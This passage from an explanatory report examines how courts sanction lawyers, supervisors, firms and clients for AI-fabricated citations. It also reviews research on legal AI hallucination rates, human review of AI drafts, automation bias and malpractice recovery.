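Admitting fault doesn't always spare local counsel. Goody was also candid and still paid $1,000. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the Oregon case with 23 fabricated citations, the judge divided $95,000 of the other side's legal fees between the visiting lawyer (85%) and local counsel (15%, or $14,250), according to the New York State Bar Association.

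Receiving a draft late is a poor legal excuse for signing it unchecked, since the signer could have refused. But refusing may mean the client misses the deadline, so Goldin's 48-hour arrangement is more useful than a promise to be careful.

### Supervisors and firms

In her defence, Anderson argued that the firm hadn't known its clerk had relied on AI. She had assigned research for the motion to a new law clerk who had graduated from law school that year, and asked her to "double confirm" every citation. The clerk said she had done so, but had in fact relied on AI tools from LexisNexis.

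Kearney rejected the defence because a signer can't delegate the duty to a trusted subordinate. He also considered Anderson's later conduct. On the day the opponents pointed out one false quotation, her firm caught the clerk using undisclosed AI in two other cases, but a week later Anderson filed a reply brief without rechecking the motion. After the judge demanded an explanation, her firm ran AI detectors on the clerk's account of the citations when it needed to read the cases.

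Anderson also fired the clerk, and Kearney criticised her for doing that before correcting the filing. He fined Anderson $4,000, payable from her own money to a legal project for small businesses. She also had to send the project his decision and her firm's new AI policy, ask it to share them with its members, and copy in the judges and lawyers in the two other cases. Goldin had to send his own policy to the Philadelphia association of intellectual property lawyers. Many firms adopt an AI policy after an embarrassment and then forget it, which is harder to do when judges and competitors have a copy.

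Kearney did not sanction Anderson's firm, although Rule 11 says a firm must be held jointly responsible for a violation by its partner, associate or employee "absent exceptional circumstances". Under *Pavelic*, judges could sanction only the individual signer, but the rule's drafters reversed that in 1993. Castel applied the current rule to the firm in *Mata*.

Rankin sanctioned neither firm in *Wadsworth*. Morgan & Morgan had shown that it trained staff not to use its AI platform as Ayala did, and had since added a warning that users must verify the results. Goody's firm had played no part. Rankin observed that the rule doesn't define exceptional circumstances. Kearney imposed the fine on Anderson "rather than her law firm" without discussing the presumption.

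These decisions are hard to reconcile with the word "must", because there is nothing exceptional about a firm that trains its staff. Kearney's practical reason is easier to accept. A fine may barely affect the person who caused it if the firm pays it as a business expense, and he forbade Anderson to treat the fine that way. Joint liability makes more sense in a case like *Lacey*, where nobody at either firm checked a brief that passed between them.

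State courts apply their own rules. The New York State Bar Association describes *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, in which a lawyer admitted in 2024 used AI to write an argument, didn't check it and then falsely denied using AI. Her supervisor told the judge that he didn't know how to use AI. The judge fined them $1,000 each and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 towards the other side's costs because its leaders had not put proper safeguards in place. Five months later, a New York appeals court made the lawyer pay most of a similar total, ordering $8,000 from him and $2,500 from his firm, according to Loudon (2026).

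| Case | Drafter | Others who signed or supervised | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | No penalty | No penalty | $31,100 between two firms |
| *Wadsworth* | $3,000 and removal from the case | $1,000 each | No penalty |
| *Fenix* | $3,000 | $10,000, on one lawyer and the firm | Included in the $10,000 |
| *Lifetime Well* | Lost her job; no court penalty | $4,000 for the lead lawyer; a letter for local counsel | No penalty |
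| *Cassata* | $1,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 |

Training protected Morgan & Morgan, but it did not protect the supervisors in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a federal case in Mississippi that the New York State Bar Association also covers. A junior lawyer and her two supervisors had all attended a course on AI ethics. After the firm discovered invented citations in one memorandum, it limited staff to a single AI product. It later emerged that the junior lawyer had broken this policy and drafted at least ten filings with hallucinations. The judge removed all three lawyers from the case and ordered the firm to audit itself. A policy gives a firm less protection once the firm has been warned about a particular person, because someone then needs to read that person's work.

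Regulators can also discipline supervisors. In *Matter of Zareh*, a New York court publicly censured a lawyer who had filed an unreviewed, AI-assisted brief in Texas, partly because he had failed to supervise the associate who drafted it.

Unlike Morgan's, the name of the partner supervising the bakery's case isn't on the brief, so Rule 11 would most likely affect the partner only through a penalty on the firm. The greater personal risk is a state bar complaint about poor supervision, though a judge may occasionally fine a supervisor directly, as one in California did in 2026.

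### Research from the client

Sometimes the invented cases come from the client. In June 2025 the English High Court decided *Ayinde v Haringey* together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for about £89 million. The papers in *Al-Haroun* cited 45 authorities, of which 18 did not exist. The client, Hamad Al-Haroun, had found them with publicly available AI tools and other online sources. His solicitor put them before the court without checking them.

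Al-Haroun apologised and took responsibility, but the judges put the professional blame on his solicitor. They found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for the accuracy of legal research, rather than the other way round. There was no evidence that he knew the cases were false, so they ruled out contempt of court, but they referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

American lawyers may face the same problem more often as clients try to save money. Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research* reports that a federal judge in Connecticut told lawyers to push back on such demands, because the technology "aims to please" and can misstate the law. A client's instruction doesn't change what the lawyer certifies. If the bakery's owner had supplied *Harlow Bakeries* herself, the lead lawyer would still have had to look it up.

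In *Ayinde*, a very junior barrister cited five cases that didn't exist in a homeless man's claim against a London council. The judges thought there was enough evidence to start contempt proceedings against her but chose not to, partly because of her inexperience. They referred her to the Bar Standards Board and her instructing solicitor to his regulator. They also raised questions about the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work.

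Most English barristers are self-employed and share premises and staff in groups called chambers, so they have no firm that could be held responsible in the way Rule 11 assumes. The High Court addressed this by naming heads of chambers, as well as managing partners of solicitors' firms, among those who must take practical steps. It warned that judges in future hearings of this kind would ask whether those leaders had done so. A head of chambers who has done nothing may therefore have to explain that to a judge, even without having seen the document.

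### Opponents who don't notice

The landlord's lawyers could have spotted the invented case, *Harlow Bakeries*, before the judge's clerk did. They owe the bakery nothing, and neither Rule 11 nor the American conduct rules require them to vouch for someone else's brief, but they can still face consequences for missing an invented case.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, nearly all the quotations in one side's opening brief were fabricated. According to Ham, the court fined the lawyer $10,000 and referred him to the State Bar, but did not make him pay the other side's legal fees, because their lawyers hadn't reported the fabrications and had apparently learned of them only from the court. The judge in *Billups* similarly criticised opposing lawyers for their silence and told everyone in the case to flag AI misuse from then on.

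Losing a fee award seems a proportionate consequence. A lawyer who doesn't look up the other side's main cases has served the client badly, whoever invented them. A duty to check every citation would be excessive, because it would make the innocent side pay for the other side's carelessness in every case. Opponents also sometimes have no chance to check, as in *Lacey*, where both sides filed at the same time.

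### The client

Wilner acknowledged that Mrs Lacey was not at fault, but he struck out her lawyers' briefs and refused all the evidence they had asked for. He reasoned that lawyers would stop using fake law if it made their clients lose. In *Wadsworth*, the lawyers withdrew their motions, and the family largely lost its chance to limit the evidence at trial. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a 2026 decision of the federal court in Manhattan, Failla went much further.

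A toy company sued Affable Avenue and other defendants for trademark infringement and for encouraging the sale of stolen goods. Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims, but 14 of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors and then told the court. Judge Failla ordered Feldman to explain. His response attributed to *Mata* a quotation that came from a law firm's article about the case. While waiting for a hearing on sanctions, he filed another brief that cited another nonexistent case.

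At the hearing Feldman admitted that he hadn't checked the first brief himself. He had put it through three rounds of review by AI programs. He knew of a bar association library where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis, but said he hadn't had time to go.

Failla entered default judgment against Affable, which lost without any ruling on whether the toy company's allegations were true. The amount it owes depends on a later decision. She weighed bad faith, harm to others, a pattern of misconduct, failure to correct it and the likelihood of more. All five factors concerned Feldman's conduct, and she made no finding that Affable knew about it.

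She held Affable responsible for Feldman's conduct, citing *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), in which the Supreme Court ruled that each party "is deemed bound by the acts of his lawyer-agent". The lower court in *Link* had dismissed an injured man's lawsuit after his lawyer missed a conference with the judge. The Supreme Court reasoned that the man had chosen the lawyer freely and so had to accept the consequences. Reviving the lawsuit would have penalized the railroad for his lawyer's failure, and he could still sue the lawyer.

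This is a strong argument when someone innocent has to lose. If the bakery's lawyers file two weeks late, either the bakery or the landlord must bear the consequences, and only the bakery chose those lawyers.

It is weaker in *Flycatcher*. Companies can't represent themselves in federal court, so Affable had to have a lawyer, though it could choose which one. It presumably hired Feldman because it couldn't do the legal research itself, and a client in that position has no practical way to spot a false citation. The court addressed its warnings to Feldman, who had a strong reason to keep them from his client.

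Failla did not have to make the toy company bear the consequences either. She could have struck out the motion, charged Feldman for everyone's wasted time and required Affable to find another lawyer and answer the claims. She wrote that she had carefully considered lesser sanctions, but her opinion does not discuss removing Feldman. The Sixth Circuit removed the lawyer in *Farris*. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, which Kearney cites, a federal judge in Pennsylvania barred the lawyer from the case and ordered him to tell his client about the sanctions and that the client would need new counsel to file again. If Failla had warned Affable directly in August 2025 and it had kept Feldman, the default judgment would have been much easier to defend.

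The result also fits poorly with Rule 11, which bars judges from fining clients for their lawyers' bad legal arguments, because a default judgment can cost the client far more than a fine.

A judge ordered a New York lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, and noted that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. Law360's summary doesn't name the case, but it is almost certainly this one, so the money would go to MacMull's side. Affable gets none of it, and its likely remedy is a malpractice claim, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) pointed out.

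State judges in New York have divided costs between client and lawyer in different ways. According to Public Personnel Law (2025), one judge made the defendants and their lawyer jointly liable for the costs of dealing with unchecked AI citations, so the other side could collect the whole amount from the defendants. In another New York court order, the judge made the lawyer pay "with no charge to the former clients".

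The appeals court in *LeTennier* distinguished more carefully between the lawyer's responsibility and the client's. It ordered the lawyer alone to pay $5,000 for the invented citations, and ordered lawyer and client to pay $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal. The client had filed several motions himself. Clients can fairly be held responsible for decisions they took part in, such as whether to appeal, but looking up citations is the lawyer's job.

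### When an agent did the drafting

So far, judges have had a human drafter to question. Ayala could explain which requests he had typed, and the lawyer in *Lacey* could hand over his outline. If the bakery's firm had used an agentic tool to research, draft and revise the brief, the closest equivalent to a human drafter would depend on how the firm had set up the tool.

If the lead lawyer instructed the agent and then signed the result, they would be both drafter and signer, with no junior colleague to share the blame. If the junior lawyer started the agent, their position would resemble that of the lawyer in *Lacey*, who knew where the text came from and should have told his colleagues. If the firm had configured the agent to prepare a response whenever an opponent filed a motion, no individual would have passed anything on, though the person who chose the tool and its settings would come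 closest to having done so.

For citations, it hardly matters who handled the draft. Kearney held that a signer's certification "applies regardless of workflow, staffing model, or internal delegation", and every judge discussed here would expect somebody to read the cases. If an AI agent made the error, the firm would also struggle to defend itself as Morgan & Morgan did, by showing that an employee had departed from his training, because the agent would have been doing what the firm set it up to do. Ham warns that in a busy practice a single flawed AI workflow could produce dozens of defective filings before anyone notices.

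Responsibility for errors of fact is harder to assign. Suppose the agent misfiles the owner's email of March 2021, so the brief gives the wrong date for her first complaint. The lead lawyer reads every case and asks the owner about the dates. She answers from memory and gives the same wrong date, and the lawyer signs. A judge might well call that a reasonable inquiry, in which case the lawyer has not broken Rule 11. Neither has the firm, because its liability under the rule depends on a violation by one of its people. The bakery may still lose its case over that email.

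## Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

The rules on competence, certification and supervision all rely on someone at the firm finding the errors in an AI draft before it goes out. How well that works depends on how many errors the draft contains and what share the reviewer finds.

### How often AI gets the law wrong

Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT's case citations fail. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each the default for free users in its day. The answers contained more than 8,000 case citations, which they looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as failed if the case did not exist or if its volume and page belonged to a case with a different name.

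About 25% of the GPT-3.5 citations failed. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o version from August 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures leave out false quotations and misstated holdings, so the full error rate was higher. Newer versions also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a reviewer who may know the landmarks from memory has more cases to look up. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited was a landmark with over 500 later citations, while the median case that one GPT-4o version cited had 105.

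*Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, Surani and co-authors, 2025) reports hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research products, but it tested older tools. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that public defenders in New Jersey found problems in 66% of the answers that Google's NotebookLM, also an older tool, gave to 100 questions.

Even a low error rate per statement can leave errors in many documents. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that combine a search method with a language model. In the best one, which used GPT-5, 1.5% of statements about European data protection law lacked support. But answers averaged about 18 statements, and 20% of answers had at least one unsupported statement.

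The best evidence on models released since mid-2026 comes from Thailand. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions and checked every statute section they cited. Working from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Some small models that anyone can download did far worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, for example, invented 53% of the sections it cited.

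The leading models had more trouble finding the *right* law. Even with a search tool, they found the sections the court had relied on for only some of the questions. When the researchers supplied those sections, the commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers.

Models can also cite the correct section but apply the wrong version of it. In one Thai case from 2014, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the section in force did not list siblings. Parliament added them in 2015. A model that read the current text answered that the sister should get the money. A reviewer who looked up the citation would have found a real section that supports this answer.

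Thai law has a fixed list of numbered sections, while American lawyers cite from millions of decisions, so the near-zero rate of invented citations may not carry over. Nobody appears to have published the same test for American case law. If the pattern holds there, reviewers will find fewer invented citations in drafts from the best models. The errors that remain will mostly be missing, outdated or misapplied law, which a quick lookup doesn't expose.

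Misstated holdings may often start with a question that has no good answer. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from American court opinions with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and asked which of several descriptions belonged there. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six ordinary language models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most were cheap models on low reasoning settings, and stronger ones would probably do better. But the bakery's junior lawyer made the same kind of request by asking for decisions holding that the three years start when the tenant finds the rot. If the state has no such decision, the tool may offer the closest one it can find.

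### Checking with a second program

A firm could have software check the draft. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs, they scored each checker in two ways. *Recall* is the share of planted errors that the checker found. *Precision* is the share of its flags that were correct. The F1 score combines them, and it is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

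Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the best F1 score, 68.8%, when it ran the company's Opus 4.8 model. The score combines its precision of 76.1% and its recall of 62.8%. For every 100 planted errors, it found about 63 and raised about 20 false alarms. GPT-5 with search tools found about 84 but raised more than 120 false alarms, so its F1 score was 55.0%.

F1 weights missed errors and false alarms equally, but a lawyer can be sanctioned for missing a fabrication, whereas a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. Many lawyers would therefore do better with GPT-5, despite its lower score.

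About a quarter of the citations in the test set contained an error, far more than in most real briefs. If only 2% of a brief's citations were wrong, and Claude Code flagged sound citations as often as it did in the test, roughly five of every six flags would be false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid.

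Some of GPT-5's misses look fixable. More than a third were citations it had not finished checking when it reached the test's limit of 30 steps, and it often wasted steps by repeating a search that had already failed. Real briefs would be harder, though, because half of the test excerpts contained two citations or fewer, while the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000.

Checking is easier when the software has the text of the right opinion. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and asked whether 3,396 short claims matched them. The best models were right up to 97% of the time. They were worse at detecting when an opinion didn't address a point than when it contradicted one. Accuracy dropped most on claims that mentioned a plausible precedent the opinion never cited.

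A reviewer can also use a second model to decide which answers to check. In Demir's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of questions. Accepting its answer only when a cheap second model agreed cut that to 9.4%, but raised the share of questions that people reviewed unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%.

But agreement between programs can't replace reading the cases, as Steven Feldman's three rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher* proved.

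### How people review AI work

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of law students working with AI. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly. In a larger trial a year later, 127 students did six realistic tasks, such as writing a client email or analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a legal research tool, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025).

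*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of six tasks, and that both AI tools, o1-preview and Vincent AI, significantly improved the quality of the work. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that the evidence on accuracy was mixed. The finished assignments contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and three with Vincent AI.

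Students had missed those hallucinations. If every student finished, they completed about 250 assignments with each tool, so 11 is a small number, but we can't tell from the trial how many others they removed. The students also had no client, judge or licence to worry about, and might have checked more carefully if they had.

In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 students summarised a rule from five sources, and those who used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did 50% to 70% better. They also did better on a later memo that everyone wrote without AI. Every student then had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini. Weaker memos often improved, but some stronger ones got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Some good writers evidently accepted changes they should have rejected. One of the researchers, Daniel Schwarcz, thinks tiredness and time pressure may have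 contributed, Law360 reports in *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Lawyers often face both when they review a brief before a deadline.

The best measurements of how many errors reviewers catch come from debt cases in Los Angeles. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor asks for a default judgment, and court staff spend about four minutes checking the papers against more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the creditor had won. In 4% of them, defects should have prevented any judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and another 32% needed correction before judgment. No AI had reviewed these cases, and the errors got through because staff had very little time.

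The researchers then gave 66 law students an 80-minute training session and up to ten minutes for each case. Half had an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the evidence from the file. On average, these students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster than the others.

| Kind of defect | Number in the test | Found without AI | Found with AI |
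|---|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Should have reduced the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Needed a correction | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The percentages are rough because the number of defects is small, but they suggest that a trained reviewer with a checklist misses between one in seven and two in five errors. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without AI had got right.

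### Trusting the machine too much

That last mistake is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. It produces two kinds of error, and the bakery's lead lawyer makes both, accepting the invented *Harlow Bakeries* because it appears in the draft and overlooking the state supreme court's adverse ruling because the draft doesn't mention it.

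The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favorable view of AI. Reviewing a brief involves the same difference in effort, since a lawyer can accept a citation without doing any work but has to open the opinion to challenge it.

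Misstated holdings take the most effort to challenge. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described an AI research tool's plausible answer on whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The cited case was real but did not say what the tool had claimed.

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, that a lawyer who finds the first few paragraphs accurate may relax just as the model starts to make things up. They base this on a mathematical model of a single, much simplified part of a language model, and they have no data on reviewers. But the precaution this suggests takes little effort, so a lawyer who has time to check only some citations should not start at the top and stop when things look fine.

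Not all the evidence points to over-trust. Some American judges see a computer-generated score of the risk of releasing a defendant. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on such aids, found little sign that judges over-rely on them, and the first field trial, with 1,891 participants, found no measurable effect. These results may not apply to lawyers reviewing AI drafts, because a judge can easily ignore a score, while a lawyer who rejects a draft has to write the brief.

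Experience with fabricated citations may help reviewers catch errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Finding fakes may have made students more careful, or careful students may have been more likely to find them.

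### A brief with 30 citations

Suppose a firm's AI tool gets 2% of citations wrong, and each brief has 30 citations. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.98 to the 30th power, or about 55%, so about 45% of unchecked briefs contain at least one error. If a reviewer catches 90% of errors, 0.2% of citations are still wrong, and about 6% of briefs contain an error. If the reviewer catches half, about 26% of briefs do.

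The inputs below are all assumptions, including the time each check takes.

| Review | Time per brief | Briefs that still contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45% |
| Look up each case, one minute each, catching half of the errors | 30 minutes | 26% |
| Read the relevant pages, six minutes each, catching 90% | 3 hours | 6% |
| Two people read the relevant pages separately | 6 hours | 0.6% |

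Proper reading takes two and a half hours longer than the quick lookup, which adds $1,000 at $400 an hour. It leaves about 20 more briefs in every 100 free of errors, so each additional error-free brief costs about $5,000. The client may lose much more than that if a judge strikes the brief.

The bottom row is optimistic because it assumes the two readers miss different errors. If the pages are misleading, both readers may misread them in the same way, and the second reader adds little.

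The calculation also assumes that errors fall at random. In practice they tend to cluster, for instance where there is little legal authority, so fewer briefs contain errors than the calculation predicts, but the flawed ones contain several. The study by Das and colleagues suggests that the simple formula is still fairly close. With 1.5% of statements unsupported and 18 statements in an answer, the formula predicts that 24% of answers will contain an unsupported statement, and the study found 20%.

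The error rate before review matters as much as the reviewer. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, 87% of unchecked briefs would contain an error, and 18% still would after review by the reviewer who catches 90%. If a newer model got one citation in 1,000 wrong, 3% of its unchecked briefs would contain an error, a smaller share than would remain after the careful reviewer checked briefs at the 2% rate. A firm can reduce invented cases more by changing tools than by checking harder. This applies only to errors that somebody has measured, and rates for omitted rulings and misstated holdings are much harder to find.

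### What a clean sample proves

The ABA's Opinion 512 lets a lawyer check less if the tool has done well in a test. For example, the firm reviewing 400 bakery leases could check less if it first tried its tool on 60 old contracts, read every one in full and found no mistakes in the summaries.

The tool might still make mistakes in 5% of contracts. At that rate, the chance of 60 clean results in a row is 0.95 to the 60th power, or a little under 5%. Statisticians usually rule out a rate that makes the results this unlikely, so 60 clean contracts rule out error rates above about 5% but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate is three divided by the number of tests, if all of them are clean. For the bakery chain, a 5% rate would mean 20 bad summaries among the 400 leases. The firm would need about 300 clean tests to bring the limit down to 1%. One mistake among the 60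 would raise the limit to about 8%.

The calculation also assumes that whoever read the test contracts would have noticed every mistake. If the error rate were 2%, a reader who notices only half the mistakes would still report a clean test most of the time. If that reader finds no mistakes in 60 contracts, the result rules out only error rates above about 10%.

Sampling can still be useful. A 5% error rate may be acceptable if the summaries only help the lawyer decide which leases to read in full, but not if a single missed clause could let a landlord end the lease when the business is sold. A lawyer can search all 400 leases for mentions of a change of ownership, read each lease that has one, and sample the rest.

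### Does checking cancel the time saved?

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argued in 2025 that lawyers may gain little from AI overall, because the more of their work it does, the more output they have to verify. He calls this the verification-value paradox.

The arithmetic sometimes supports him. If the 30 cited decisions each take 20 minutes to read properly, checking them takes ten hours, as long as the bakery's brief in the earlier billing example would have taken to write without AI. A lawyer writing without AI also has to read the cases, but does so while working out the argument. A lawyer checking an AI draft reads them to test the draft's argument, and may have to start again if it fails.

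The trials provide partial evidence on whether reviewers catch errors. The productivity gains in the 2025 trial account for the time students spent checking, although some of the gain may have come from checking too little. The Los Angeles trial is better evidence, because the students with AI were both faster and more accurate. Checking was quick there because the assistant quoted the relevant line of the file, so a student could confirm the date of a last payment by comparing two lines of text. For requirements that took more reasoning, such as whether each sale of the debt had been proved, the time saved was smaller and could have been due to chance.

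Yuvaraj's argument is therefore strongest for legal judgment and weakest for finding facts in a large file. Most briefs need both, so a lawyer may save hours searching the bakery's emails but no time checking whether the cited decisions support the argument about the three-year limit.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it, while the system's reputation survives. She calls that person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and handed control to pilots who were unprepared to fly the plane by hand.

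On this view, requiring a signature may do nothing except add people to blame. This objection would be a poor defence for the lawyers in the well-known cases. LoDuca, who signed the brief in *Mata*, could have looked up six cases or refused to sign, and nobody was rushing him. He had far more control than a pilot with a few minutes to save a plane.

A reviewer with too much to review has a much stronger excuse for missing errors. Suppose the bakery's firm adopts an agentic tool and gives a junior lawyer 40 finished documents a day to approve. That leaves 12 minutes per document in an eight-hour day, less time than trained law students in Los Angeles took to audit one debt file for the researchers. The junior lawyer's name goes on the approval log, and the partners can say that a human reviewed everything. Careful reading is impossible at that pace, so the fault lies mainly with whoever set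 it.

The legal duty of supervision is meant to keep errors from getting past review. But a judge or regulator will usually see one bad document and the name on it, and may never learn how many others that person had to approve the same day. A firm can make rushed reviews visible by recording how long each one took.

### When judges sign

Judges, too, read drafts by other people. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, notes that some now acknowledge using AI to draft opinions. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew decisions that contained AI errors.

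After Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, a lawyer pointed out that his opinion contained false quotations and reported the wrong outcome for three cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education with an order that named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

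In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, published the judges' explanations. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. A law clerk in Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Both judges wrote that the drafts had gone out before their usual review.

Both offices had a review process, but in each, the judge's signature appeared on a decision that had skipped it. This is hard for outsiders to detect because a signed order looks the same whether or not anyone checked it. The litigants' lawyers caught the errors. Their clients stood to lose and they had no reason to trust the author, so they had an incentive to read every line.

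Rule 11 doesn't cover judges, so the remedies were internal. Neals put his ban on AI in writing, having previously only told staff about it. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review each draft independently and requires staff to print every cited case and attach it to the final draft.

### A review that works

According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), lawyers must check AI-drafted work in proportion to the task and the tool. Research on reviewers suggests how to do this well.

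Reviewers need easy access to the source. The students in Los Angeles did well with quotations they could check against the file, and *Trusting the Tool* summarises work suggesting that people over-rely on AI less when checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task themselves. An explanation without evidence can make people trust a wrong answer more. A drafting tool that links each claim to the right page of the opinion is therefore safer than one that explains its reasoning at length. The reviewer still has to open the court's own text, because a tool can misquote a source even while linking to it.

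Reviewers should form a view before they see the AI's. Asking people to decide first also reduces over-reliance. A lawyer can do this by reading the cited pages, noting what the court held, and then comparing that note with the draft. The same habit helps catch omissions. If the bakery's lead lawyer had spent half an hour searching for rulings on the three-year limit before opening the draft, the search would probably have turned up the adverse decision, which nothing in the draft could have pointed to.

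Reviewers also need enough time before the deadline to check the work. Schwarcz advises against using AI when tired or close to a deadline, and Jeffrey Goldin's 48-hour rule for receiving filings in the *Lifetime Well* case was also meant to protect time for review.

Firms could measure their reviewers too, though few seem to do it. A partner could plant 20 errors of different kinds in a copy of an old brief, so that none can reach a court, and count how many the reviewer finds. Finding 18 suggests a catch rate of 90%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the firm should repeat the test. Knowing which kinds of error the reviewer misses would be more useful than knowing the score.

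Finally, the review should leave a record that a second person can inspect. Wingate's printed cases do this with little effort. If the bakery's firm had tried to attach the relevant pages of all twenty decisions to the brief before the lead lawyer signed, it would have found pages for nineteen and none for *Harlow Bakeries*.

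## Who compensates the client, and what does insurance cover?

Some errors will get past even a firm that prints every cited case. When one costs the client money, court sanctions rarely help, because the money usually goes to the court or the other side. In Chicago, Goldberg Segalla lawyers used ChatGPT to prepare filings for the city's housing authority in a lead-paint case that ended in judgments of more than $32 million for two families. The filings contained fake quotations and citations. The judge ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and one of its lawyers to pay $10,000, all of it to the families' law firm, according to Cities 92.9, a local news outlet. The housing authority received none of that money. Weilbacher (2025) reports that Goldberg Segalla had billed the authority more than $389,900 for the case, and that the authority did not expect to be billed for work connected with the AI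 errors.

A client who wants more than a smaller bill usually has to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

### The case within the case

Suppose the rot cost the bakery $500,000 in ruined equipment and lost trade. The judge discovers that *Harlow Bakeries* is made up, strikes the brief and dismisses the lawsuit against the landlord because no opposition remains. The bakery then sues its law firm and must prove duty, breach, causation and loss.

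The bakery can easily show that the firm owed it a duty, because the firm agreed to act for it. *Fessing Up* (Washington State Bar News, 2025) addresses breach by applying Washington's jury instruction, which requires the "skill, care, diligence, and knowledge" of a reasonable lawyer, to unchecked citations. A client normally needs another lawyer to testify as an expert on breach, but a jury can probably see without one why citing a nonexistent case is wrong. It would need more help with a misstated holding.

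Causation is harder to prove. In most American states, the bakery has to show that it would more likely than not have won if its lawyers had done the work properly. The court therefore holds a "trial within a trial", in which the bakery argues its old case against the landlord again. Its former lawyers, who argued the bakery's side a year earlier, now argue that it would have lost anyway. The bakery must also prove loss, and in many states it gets nothing if the landlord was bankrupt and could never have paid.

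If the court decides that the three years began when the owner found the rot in March 2023, the bakery can recover its $500,000 from the firm. But if the state's highest court has already ruled that time runs from the first leak, which was in March 2021, the deadline was March 2024 and the bakery sued 22 months late. It would have lost with a perfect brief too, so it recovers nothing for its claim, even if the judge fines the lead lawyer.

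That result could reverse if the owner hired the firm as soon as she found the rot, because the lawyers then had a year to sue and missed the deadline. The bakery would have a strong malpractice claim for that failure, and the AI brief would hardly matter.

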